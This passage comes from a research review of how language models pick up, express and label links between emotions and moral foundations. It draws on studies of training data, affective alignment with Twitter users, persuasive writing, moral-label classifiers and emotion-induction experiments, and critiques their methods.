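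Other researchers have deliberately changed the training text, but they measured skills instead of views. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on differently filtered text. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about people's motives and reactions, the model trained on the unfiltered mix scored 49.9 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu model, whose text had fewer comments and forums, scored 47.9, and the DCLM-fasttext model, whose text had more, scored 50.7. Scores rose with the share of comments and forums, as they would if forum posts helped, but the filters also changed much else about the text, and differences this small could be due to chance. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found that scores on most tests can vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 points between models of this size trained on the same text from different random starting points.

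Data attribution traces a model's answer back to the training documents that most influenced it. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues that used this approach for factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning. If a model continues an angry prompt with an accusation of cheating, the method could help show whether forum posts or other kinds of text led to that accusation.

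None of these studies measured emotions and moral foundations together. Feng's experiment makes it plausible that social media could pass on such links, and the political correlations are consistent with this. He et al. go further and hypothesize that social media in pretraining explains why models' tone on COVID-19 is closer to that of liberals. Neither they nor Saim and Jiang examined any training text.

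### Other routes to the same behaviour

A model could connect disgust with degradation without learning anything from social media. Fiction often shows a character feeling guilt after a betrayal or compassion for a hurt child. Novels describe such feelings more fully than most posts do, often together with the event that caused them. Public-domain books supplied only 0.2 per cent of the tokens in Dolma, but models also learn from creative writing on web pages, as the table above shows.

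Dictionaries and word lists could pass on these links in a more compact form. A dictionary may define disgust by reference to something foul. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary lists 3,270 words with the probability that readers associate each one with each foundation. More than 500 people produced these ratings by highlighting passages in nearly 1,000 news articles. A model trained on both this list and an emotion lexicon could encounter "disgusting" in each, without an example of someone using the word in anger.

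Psychology texts, such as Graham and colleagues' account of moral foundations theory, state the links outright, and textbooks and encyclopedias repeat them. Academic papers made up 2.3 per cent of Dolma's tokens, nearly as much as Reddit, and academic documents make up a far larger share of the *Olmo 3* mix. Only a small fraction of this text concerns moral psychology, but a model may be able to repeat a rule that appears only a few times in its training text. Asking a chatbot which emotion goes with purity therefore mainly tests whether it can recall the theory.

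The training text may also include the annotation guides. A model could have learned from them to treat "disgusting" as a sign of degradation. If researchers then used that model to label posts, the results would reflect the guides' convention.

A model's output might give some evidence of which route it learned from. The theorists' table pairs authority with respect and fear, whereas the news tweets and legal reports in the previous section paired subversion with anger. If a model continued stories of defiance with anger, its output would resemble those texts more than the theory. But visitors in Berlin also reported anger at violations of authority, so novelists presumably describe it too. Such output could therefore be evidence against the textbook route without showing that the model learned the link from social media.

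Models also learn from other models. For much of the second training stage, the *Olmo 3* developers used text that language models had generated or rewritten. If one of those models tended to answer accounts of harm with compassion, the new model could learn this tendency from it, along with mathematics and general knowledge.

### What instruction tuning could change

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep training the model to predict the next word, now on example conversations with good answers. In preference training, they take pairs of answers and raise the probability of the one that people or another model preferred.

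These steps could weaken a link. If the example answers respond to angry users in a calm and practical tone, the model no longer minimizes its loss by continuing in the same angry tone. With enough of this training, the change might extend to prompts that don't look like conversations.

The link could also remain but become hard to see. A chatbot's answers are in effect another genre, so a model might keep the 0.375 probability for tweets but use a much lower one when it answers questions. A researcher who asked it about the landlord would get balanced advice, but might still see the original pairing after asking it to continue a furious tweet.

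Human feedback could also add links. When someone is in pain, raters may well prefer an answer that expresses compassion over one that only gives instructions. Preference training would then connect compassion with harm, even if the base model had learned no such connection. A chatbot's sympathy for victims is therefore weak evidence about the posts in its training text.

The later training steps can strengthen patterns as well as suppress them, as research on political opinions shows. Ceron and colleagues found about 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the pretraining corpora, compared with 6.3 times as many in the fine-tuning conversations for Olmo 3 and 4.5 times as many in its preference data. The base model already leaned in the same direction on the policies, so the later training mostly strengthened its existing positions. Emotions and moral foundations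 would be much easier to count in fine-tuning text than in pretraining text, since the Olmo 3 conversations take up 3 gigabytes and the pretraining corpus about 4,000.

Researchers can look for such changes by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, but this comparison is imperfect because the base model may already respond somewhat like a chatbot. For example, the second training stage of the *Olmo 3* base model included about 6 billion tokens of instructions and answers.

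### Matched models with and without the posts

Researchers could measure how much social media contributes by comparing models that are identical except for the social media in their training text, and suitable pairs already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 versions of training text, including a later release of Dolma with the Reddit posts removed. They published models trained with and without Reddit in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each with three random starting points. They evaluated the models on ten general benchmarks, none of which measures links between emotions and foundations.

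To test this, researchers could write openings in the style of Reddit posts, each in an angry, a disgusted, a compassionate and a calm version, and continuations that express cheating, harm or degradation without using any emotion words. For each model, they would calculate the probability of every continuation after every opening. If models learn the link between anger and cheating from Reddit, angry openings should raise the probability of the cheating continuations, relative to the harm and degradation ones, more in models trained with Reddit posts than in models trained without them. This difference between models should also be larger for Reddit-style openings than for openings with the same content in the style of a news report.

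Comparing the three random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. Only the billion-parameter models have three complete training runs, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped the extra runs for smaller models after a quarter of the planned computation. The billion-parameter models are also very small by current standards, and a model that barely distinguishes a forum post from a news report might show no difference for that reason alone.

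If the two models did not differ, the result would be hard to interpret, because removing the Reddit collection leaves the comment sections and forums among the web pages, and both models would still learn from social media. A difference would also be ambiguous. More of everything else replaces Reddit in the second model's training data, so that model might differ only because its training data contained less informal writing.

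A stronger experiment would change only which emotions are paired with which moral topics. In the first section's example, researchers could swap emotional sentences such as "I'm furious" between posts until the number of the 200 angry posts that concerned cheating fell from 75 to 30, the number expected by chance. Anger and cheating would be as common as before, and the model would learn from the same amount of informal text. If a model trained on the altered posts showed a weaker link, the pairing must have been responsible.

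Researchers could use the same method to test the rival routes by removing papers on moral psychology or swapping the emotions in works of fiction, then comparing the effects. *DataDecide* has no versions with these changes, so they would have to train new models. They could then give both models in each pair the same instruction tuning and check whether the difference between them persists, shrinks, or disappears from their answers but remains in the posts they write.

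## The emotional and moral tone of what models write

A much cheaper alternative to training matched models is to have finished models write about a topic and compare the results with people's posts about it. This comparison can show whether a model's tone resembles people's, but not where the model learned it.

### Affective alignment

Zihao He and colleagues compared 36 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with American Twitter users, using about 9 million tweets on the pandemic from 2020 and 2021 and about 12 million on abortion and Roe v. Wade, mostly from 2022. They divided both sets of tweets into narrow topics, such as mask mandates, and classified users as liberal or conservative by the news sites they linked to.

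Each model wrote 2,000 posts on each topic, using prompts drawn at random from ten wordings. The default prompts asked for a tweet, while the partisan prompts asked for one from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. SpanEmo and DAMF then labelled both the models' posts and those written by people.

Affective alignment is how closely the tone of a model's text matches that of a group of people writing on the same topic. For each topic t, He and colleagues took the distribution of labels in the human tweets, D(t), and in the model's posts, D̂(t). They subtracted the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) between the two from 1, then averaged the results over all n topics:

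S = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JSD(D̂(tᵢ), D(tᵢ))]

To find the distance between two distributions, P and Q, one first averages them to get a third, M. One then calculates how far each is from M, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, and takes the square root of the mean:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = ½(P + Q)

The distance, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If people's posts on a topic were 40 per cent angry and 60 per cent optimistic, and a model's were 10 per cent angry and 90 per cent optimistic, the distance would be 0.30 and the alignment 0.70.

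He and colleagues made this calculation separately for emotions and moral foundations. For emotions, they first adjusted the distributions so that confusing similar emotions would reduce alignment less than confusing opposite ones. They took the similarities from Plutchik's wheel, which arranges emotions in a circle. The wheel places anger closer to optimism (0.625) than to sadness (0.5), so replacing anger with optimism reduces alignment less than replacing it with sadness, although few readers would judge tone that way.

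### Too little anger, too much optimism

Zihao He and colleagues found that nearly every model's emotional tone was further from both liberals' and conservatives' than the two groups' tones were from each other. Results for moral foundations were similar. GPT-3.5 was less aligned with the groups than the base models were. Every model was closer to liberals on the pandemic, but the models showed no significant lean on abortion.

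The benchmark is demanding because liberals and conservatives were reacting to the same news, often mid-conversation, while the models received only a short topic name. Missing context may therefore explain part of the gap.

For mask mandates, He and colleagues looked more closely at two chat models, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2. With default or liberal prompts, both models expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. They also expressed more care and loyalty, and less harm and subversion. He and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models to be relentlessly optimistic because they worried about risks.

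A conservative prompt made both models more negative in emotions and moral foundations. He and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias that links conservatives with negative feeling. But on the pandemic, partisan prompts of either kind brought most of the chat models closer to both groups, conservative prompts more so. The default posts were so cheerful that almost anything that made them angrier would have brought them closer.

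Anger and moral violations both became more common under the same prompt, but not necessarily in the same posts. The same caveat applies to the parallel trends in tweets.

### The same totals with different links

Even a perfect alignment score would not show that a model had learned the links people make between emotions and moral foundations. For example, given 100 posts by people and 100 by a model, half of each set could be angry and half could be about cheating.

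| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, about cheating | 40 | 25 |
| Angry, not about cheating | 10 | 25 |
| Calm, about cheating | 10 | 25 |
| Calm, not about cheating | 40 | 25 |

The marginal distributions are identical, so the alignment is 1 for both emotions and foundations, but the links differ. For people, phi is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500, or 0.6. For the model it is 0, because its angry posts are no more likely to concern cheating than its calm ones. With these totals, the number of posts with both labels could be anything from 0 to 50, and phi anything from −1 to 1, without changing either alignment score.

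A model could also write far fewer angry posts than people do and still express anger only about cheating. The low scores that He and colleagues report are therefore not evidence of whether models have learned the links between emotions and moral foundations, and high scores would not have been either.

Applying the same formula to the four rows of the table instead of the totals would reveal the difference, and the alignment would be 0.73. He and colleagues could have made this comparison because they already had both kinds of label for every post. The result would have depended partly on whether SpanEmo and DAMF make the same mistakes on a model's tidy prose as on real tweets.

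### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now several generations old. Later studies suggest that the difference in emotional tone persisted in newer models, although developers have since replaced those too.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) had nine models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, in the style of particular users. Software trained to tell these replies from human ones was right at least 85 per cent of the time when the models had only a description of the user to work from. In a separate analysis of style, a reply's toxicity score was among the best clues on all three platforms, and the models' use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism also differed from people's. Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, which fits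 GPT-3.5's poor result.

Context explained some of the difference. Giving a model ten of the user's earlier replies reduced the software's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by the same user reduced it by another 2 to 10. Many of the differences in emotional vocabulary then disappeared, but toxicity remained a good clue. The models in the study by He and colleagues might also have sounded more human if their prompts had included more than a topic name.

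In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave four models about 23,000 tweets and Reddit texts on climate change. The models either replied to each text or continued it as if they were its author. They generally toned down anger, disgust, fear and sadness, often to neutral. Anger and fear were usually stronger in continuations than in replies, which supports the previous section's suggestion that a model can still write posts in a tone that doesn't appear in its chat answers.

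Unlike the other three models, Google's Gemma 2 often wrote angry continuations, whatever the emotion of the original text. Even among its replies to Reddit texts expressing disgust, 21 per cent were angry. If a model turns disgust into anger but stays on the same subject, its text will show a weaker link between disgust and degradation than the original posts.

Xu and colleagues compared the models' replies with the original posts, not with human replies. People who answer an angry post may also be calmer than its author, so the results for continuations are better evidence of a difference in tone between models and people.

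Models also repeat arguments more than people do. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compared human and model essays on 195 *New York Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1 per cent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4 per cent of the model essays.

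Such repetition would make a link between an emotion and a moral foundation look better supported in model text than it is. If a model's 2,000 posts on a topic reuse a few arguments, one angry argument about cheating could appear in hundreds of posts labeled with both anger and cheating.

### Moral language in persuasive text

Persuasive writing should be a good place to find moral and emotional language together. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, analysed arguments that people and Claude 3 Opus had written about 56 claims for an experiment at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary supplied the counts of moral words. A second word list supplied a sentiment score, which adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones. These are averages per argument:

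| | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| All moral words | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Care | 3.44 | 2.99 |
| Harm | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| Cheating | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Degradation | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Sentiment score | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Carrasco-Farré concludes that the model used more moral language but was no more emotional. The claim about moral language seems sound, although the figures are raw totals, which tend to be higher for longer arguments. The claim about emotion does not follow from the sentiment score, because an argument that combines a furious attack with a warm appeal can score the same as a dry one. The score also cannot distinguish anger from disgust.

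The paper's margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The analysis covers 672 responses to Claude's arguments, but 56 claims and four prompts would produce only 224 arguments, a third as many. The word counts the paper reports are all multiples of three, so the analysis seems to count each argument three times, once per reader. Correcting for this would make the margins about 1.7 times as wide. The differences for moral words (2.2, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.5) and for cheating would still be clear, but those for care and harm would not.

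Claude also used "suffering" about ten times as often per argument as people did, and "dignity" about five times as often. People more often wrote "love", "scams" and "bullying". These are only a few words, but they suggest that Claude wrote about harm in more abstract terms than people did.

*AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared arguments by people and three models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models' arguments were more positive and respectful, and they scored higher on emotional intensity, especially for anticipation and trust. Haidt's families of moral emotions include neither of these, so more emotional text does not necessarily contain more of the anger, disgust or compassion that the theory links to wrongdoing.

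Models may persuade more through facts than through moral language. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with British adults in experiments with almost 77,000 participants. A prompt that emphasized facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. A prompt to use moral reframing, which appeals to values the listener already holds, did worse than the plain instruction. Developers who train models to persuade may therefore be rewarding factual claims more than moral or emotional language. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

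Donation appeals would allow a better comparison of emotions and foundations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people and GPT-4.5 the same instructions for writing posts of up to 280 characters on behalf of cancer charities. The model's posts raised slightly more money. Because both sets had the same subject, length limit and instructions, researchers could check whether compassion accompanies care equally often in each, with little risk that differences in topic explain the result. But the instructions invited emotional language, so the posts show how a model writes when asked for it.

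### Models as moral labellers

Researchers and platforms can also use language models to label posts that people wrote. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared several Claude and GPT models with a smaller classifier trained for the task, using the Twitter and Reddit corpora. The table shows results on tweets for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better language models in the test. The last two columns show the classifier's results, first when trained on other tweets from the same corpus and then when trained on the Reddit comments.

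| Foundation | Share Claude missed (%) | F1, Claude | F1, trained on tweets | F1, trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Fairness | 32 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Authority | 58 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Loyalty | 68 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Purity | 65 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Claude missed about two-thirds of the tweets labelled with purity, and GPT-4o mini missed 84 per cent, so neither would be much use for testing the link between purity and disgust.

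The scoring exaggerates these failures. Skórski and Landowska counted a label as correct if any one annotator chose it, whereas Hoover and colleagues required at least half of the annotators to choose it. In the earlier example, two annotators each found degradation in 5 tweets but agreed on only 2. Under the looser rule, 8 tweets would count as degradation, and each annotator would have missed 3 of them, or 38 per cent.

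The classifier's advantage also shrinks on a new platform. It was only slightly better than Claude at finding care in tweets after being trained on Reddit, and worse at finding fairness. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from learning how these annotators labelled these topics. Fu and Rizoiu try to overcome this weakness in *Less Is Moral* (2026) with a labeller that uses signs of hate speech to help predict moral foundations. This may improve its accuracy, but it also makes hostile language part of the evidence for a moral label, so researchers should be wary of using it to measure links between anger and foundations.

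*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 on 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. The models identified hate speech fairly well, with F1 scores from 0.61 to 0.84 depending on the language and prompt. Their F1 scores for moral categories were only 0.18 to 0.44, even though an answer counted as correct if it matched any of up to three human labels. Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, so the scores in the other languages partly reflect how well a model agreed with one person.

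### Do labelling errors follow emotional wording?

These error rates are for foundations or languages, so they don't show whether models make more mistakes on angry posts than on calm ones. Such a difference would matter for measuring links. In the first section's example, half of the 150 posts about cheating are angry and half are calm. A model that finds 60 per cent of the cheating posts in each group will label 45 angry posts and 45 calm ones. If the anger labels are correct, the lift remains 2.5.

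If the model instead relied on angry wording and found 80 per cent of the angry cheating posts but only 40 per cent of the calm ones, it would still label 90 posts and miss 40 per cent overall. The published miss rate would therefore be the same, but 60 of the 90 posts would be angry and the lift would rise to 3.3.

There are reasons to expect errors of this kind. Saim and Jiang found that adding an emotion to a situation shifts models' moral ratings, though rating an act is a different task from naming a foundation. Skórski and Landowska also treated the Reddit corpus's "thin morality" comments as having no foundation, so a model that took the anger in one as a sign of harm or cheating would have produced a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4 found a foundation in 37 per cent of the Reddit comments treated as having none, but it is unknown how many of those were angry.

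Researchers could test this with pairs of posts that differ only in emotional wording. The complaint about the landlord should count as cheating with or without "I'm furious", and an angry post about a broken printer should not count as cheating. *MFTCXplain* offers another approach, because its annotators highlighted the words that led them to each moral label, and the models had to do the same. If models highlighted "disgusting" where people highlighted the act itself, that would suggest the models were inferring the label from the emotion.

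### Consequences for content moderation

He et al. give content moderation as one reason to study affective alignment. They suggest that a model with a liberal outlook might flag a comment that calls wearing a mask a personal choice, while one with a conservative outlook would leave it up. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because it measured what models write and not what they would remove. A model that writes cheerful posts about masks could still moderate other people's posts fairly.

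The labelling studies are more relevant. A platform that relied on models like those in *MFTCXplain* could often remove the right post but give the wrong reason. That may matter little if the platform only hides posts, but it matters much more if the platform tells users which rule they broke, because they may have to appeal against a charge, such as degrading a group, that doesn't fit what they wrote.

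Errors that depended on emotional wording would be more systematically unfair. A person who writes furiously about being abused might have their post removed, while a calm statement that some ethnic group is unclean stays up. Trager and colleagues found that hate speech in all four languages relied mainly on vices, especially harm, degradation and betrayal. But victims and their supporters also write about harm and betrayal, so neither a vice label nor an angry tone is enough to identify hate speech.

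A platform could check for this before using a model by having people label a sample of its posts and comparing the model's errors on angry and calm ones. It would need to count wrongful removals and missed violations separately, because a model that removes too many angry posts and misses too many calm ones can still have an acceptable average error rate.

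## Experiments that add an emotion to a moral situation

An angry post and a calm one usually differ in more than tone, so if a model judges them differently, the anger may not be the reason. Experimenters can avoid this problem with emotion induction, which means adding an emotion to a situation without changing the action. If the model's moral rating then changes, the cause must be either the added words or chance.

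In an early experiment, Mozikov and colleagues (2024) gave language models emotional prompts and had them play economic games. According to *Framing the Game* (2025), GPT-3.5's choices resembled people's, while GPT-4 played more rationally except when the prompt invoked anger. Saim and Jiang used emotional prompts with everyday moral conflicts.

### Three versions of each situation

The researchers took 4,678 situations from Social-Chem-101, a dataset of short descriptions condensed from posts on r/AmItheAsshole and other sources. They used only situations from r/AmItheAsshole that involved norms on which people were likely to disagree. They also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from the justice part of the ETHICS benchmark. These claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable, that differ by only a few words. For example, you can reasonably expect your boyfriend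 to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him.

GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion for each situation. It had six of each to choose from: compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief, or anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness. It added the emotion in a short phrase, such as "Feeling joy" or "Out of anger", without giving a reason for it. One situation came out like this:

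| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet |
| Positive | Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet. |
| Negative | Feeling sadness, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet. |

Seven models rated every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the average change from the original rating. The last two columns give the percentage of groups of justice claims in which the emotion reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims.

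| Model | r/AmItheAsshole, positive | r/AmItheAsshole, negative | Justice, positive | Justice, negative | Reversals, positive | Reversals, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +0.90 | −1.09 | 18 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +0.76 | −1.30 | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.74 | −0.13 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +0.79 | −0.10 | 3 | 4 |
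| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.42 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.22 | −0.29 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.44 | 3 | 4 |

Positive emotions generally raised ratings and negative ones lowered them. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model's ratings mostly shifted less. The shifts were about as large for situations on which most people agree as for those on which people disagree.

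On the r/AmItheAsshole situations, negative emotions slightly raised the average rating in two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B, because remorse tended to make models more lenient. When Saim and Jiang left remorse out, the other negative emotions lowered ratings on average in all seven models. Unlike remorse, relief often lowered ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected to get into trouble.

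The highest reversal rate, 20 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, amounts to about 50 of the 252 groups of justice claims. In the paper's illustration, a model first gives the reasonable claims an average of 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, but adding a negative emotion changes the averages to 4.0 and 4.5. The formula also seems to count a tie as a reversal. Because it compares the new order with the model's first ratings rather than the correct answer, a model that started with the wrong order and then corrected it would also add to the total.

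Saim and Jiang also report that the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims narrowed in 18 to 58 per cent of groups, depending on the model and the emotion. Random noise would narrow the gap in roughly half of the groups, so these figures are weak evidence that emotion blurs the distinction.

### How much the prompt contributed

The models saw all three versions together in the rating prompt, with an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". Some of the shift may be due to this wording, which implies that the ratings should change.

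Such judgments also depend on how the question is asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and asked who was at fault. When they repeated a question unchanged, the verdict varied in 4 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, and short persuasive additions altered 10.8 per cent. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, without changing the story, altered 22.8 per cent.

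The reversal rates of 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3-30B are therefore no higher than one might expect from asking the same question twice, although the two tasks are not strictly comparable. The rates of 16 to 20 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and the two smallest models when the added emotion is negative are harder to explain as noise. A cleaner experiment would show each version in a separate conversation, leave emotion out of the instructions and include a neutral addition, such as "Feeling hungry".

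The emotions are also hard to compare with one another because the selection prompt asked GPT-5.1 for the ones that best suited each situation, so compassion and anger probably went to different kinds of conflict. Saim and Jiang write that they prevented selection bias by using each emotion uniformly. But if GPT-5.1 tended to assign compassion to acts that were already easy to excuse, the large shift for compassion may partly reflect those acts.

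### The narrator's emotion as evidence

In these situations the emotion belongs to the person whose conduct the model is judging, so it is evidence about that person's character or motive. A parent who cuts off a daughter's internet access "out of anger" sounds vindictive, while one who does it sadly may have tried everything else first. A careful human judge might well rate the two parents differently, so a shift in the model's rating is not necessarily an error.

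Saim and Jiang interpret the results through affect-as-information theory, which holds that people use their own feelings as a guide when they judge something. But the models read about somebody else's feelings. Saim and Jiang also say that the harsher ratings after anger and disgust are consistent with the CAD hypothesis, but that hypothesis also concerns people's own feelings when they encounter a violation. It does not predict that an act will seem worse because the person doing it was disgusted.

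The results also aren't broken down by foundation. A lower rating after "disgust" could mean that disgust makes models more sensitive to impurity, or only that any unpleasant word makes an act sound worse. The justice claims come closest to a test, since they all concern what people deserve, which belongs to fairness. If anger had a special link with fairness, it should lower these ratings more than disgust does. But for unreasonable claims, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings fell less after anger (1.08 points) than after disgust (1.38). This doesn't support the link, but it is only weak evidence against it, because it comes from one model and the two emotions probably accompanied different claims.

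### Four human raters

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts seen in models. They base this on four annotators, who each rated 100 of the r/AmItheAsshole situations in all three versions. These are the average changes from the original ratings:

| Annotator | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
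| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| Mean | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Positive emotions raised the annotators' ratings by an average of 0.20, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, and the paper treats such a rise as typical of models. The difference between people and models therefore depends mainly on negative emotions, which also slightly raised the annotators' ratings.

That result depends heavily on the fourth annotator. Without this person, the average shift after negative emotions would be +0.04. Treating the four as a random sample of raters gives a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.5 to +1.0, which includes the averages of five of the seven models. Qwen-3-8B, the most sensitive model, is clearly outside that range at −1.15, so the annotators do differ from it. But four annotators are too few to show that people differ from GPT-5.1.

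People and models agreed on some emotions. Remorse raised the ratings of all four annotators and most models. Compassion also raised all four annotators' ratings, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Anger moved the annotators' ratings in different directions, with shifts from −1.1 to +0.6. If GPT-5.1 used the six negative emotions about equally often, each annotator saw only about 17 situations with anger, so a few unusual ones could produce this spread.

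### Paying to punish unfairness

Another kind of experiment asks models to report an emotion instead of giving them one. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player splits 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer gains nothing by doing so. Before and after each decision, observers rated how pleasant their feelings were and how aroused they felt.

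The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each simulated 1,017 participants, and each simulated participant had the age, gender and personality scores of a real one. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people, and the cost affected their decisions less. Their punishment rate rose sharply when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high at more unequal divisions.

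A more negative feeling after an unfair division was associated with more punishment in both people and models. After adjusting for cost, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.19 in people, −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 in o3-mini. The correlation was weakest in GPT-3.5, at −0.10.

The ratings and decisions could be correlated simply because unfairness affects both. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without the questions about feelings, and both people and models punished less. The drop was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same size in o3-mini as in people. People also punished slightly more after reporting a feeling than after solving a maths problem on the same response grid, so the effect in people was not just due to having an extra task.

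The experiment shows that a report of strong negative feeling affects the model's decision, but not how the model acquired the connection. Liu and colleagues argue that this manipulation rules out that models merely inherited the link from their training text. It does not, because people in stories and forum posts often describe their anger and then retaliate, and a model that had learned this pattern would also punish more once such a report appeared in its context.

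The experiment also tests only fairness. Ratings of pleasantness and arousal cannot distinguish anger from disgust, since both are unpleasant and can be intense. The result is therefore equally consistent with a general link between bad feelings and punishment and a specific link between anger and cheating.

### Emotional cues that models miss

Saim and Jiang cite earlier research as showing that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on, which appears to conflict with these results. In that research, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven older models 10,826 full posts from r/AmItheAsshole and compared the models' verdicts and explanations with those of Reddit users.

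The remark about missed cues comes from one example, in which the writer had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. Most of the models' answers weighed the sister's need for support against the value of facing her fears. The top Reddit commenter was furious that the writer had picked a moment when her sister risked an unwanted pregnancy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this as emotional context that the models failed to infer, and call for further work on whether the pattern holds more widely. The models could equally have missed a practical consequence. Two of their answers did criticize the writer for a lack of empathy.

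The broader evidence comes from software that labelled the moral themes in each explanation. Reddit users mentioned feelings more often than the models did. But GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku were much less likely to clear the writer of blame when their explanations mentioned feelings. For Claude, the drop was nearly 30 per cent.

Both findings can be true, because a model may respond strongly to the word "remorse" at the start of a single sentence and still miss distress that a reader has to infer from a long story. It may also respond to an emotion without mentioning it in its explanation. The two experiments also used different models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not add or remove any emotion, so their results don't show how much emotional cues affected the verdicts.

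The difference between naming a feeling and interpreting it also matters for remorse. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test of persuasive additions, lines such as "I feel like I messed up here" pushed verdicts towards blaming the narrator. Remorse raised acceptability in Saim and Jiang's experiment, but the two studies used different questions. An admission is evidence that someone was at fault, but it can also make what they did easier to forgive.

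### Feelings unrelated to the case

The foul smells in the human experiments had nothing to do with the acts being judged. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested models with similarly unrelated material. They placed a short story that addressed the model as "you" before each moral question. A positive story might describe a pleasant breakfast, a neutral one brushing tangled hair, and a negative one an encounter with a drunk man who smells of urine.

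One set of questions asked whether the conduct in 500 everyday situations was good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each model assigned to "wrong".

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 34 | 47 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 48 | 52 | 75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56 | 35 | 43 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 47 | 61 | 87 |

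Negative stories made all four models' judgments much harsher. Gemma judged practically everything to be wrong, which suggests it may sometimes have been judging the story instead of the situation.

The neutral stories helped distinguish the effect of adding a story from the effect of its emotion. In another test, with clear right answers, Llama 3.2 3B gave the moral option a probability of 96 per cent without a story, 75 per cent after a neutral one and 66 per cent after a negative one. Most of the drop came from adding any story. Saim and Jiang's design cannot separate the two effects.

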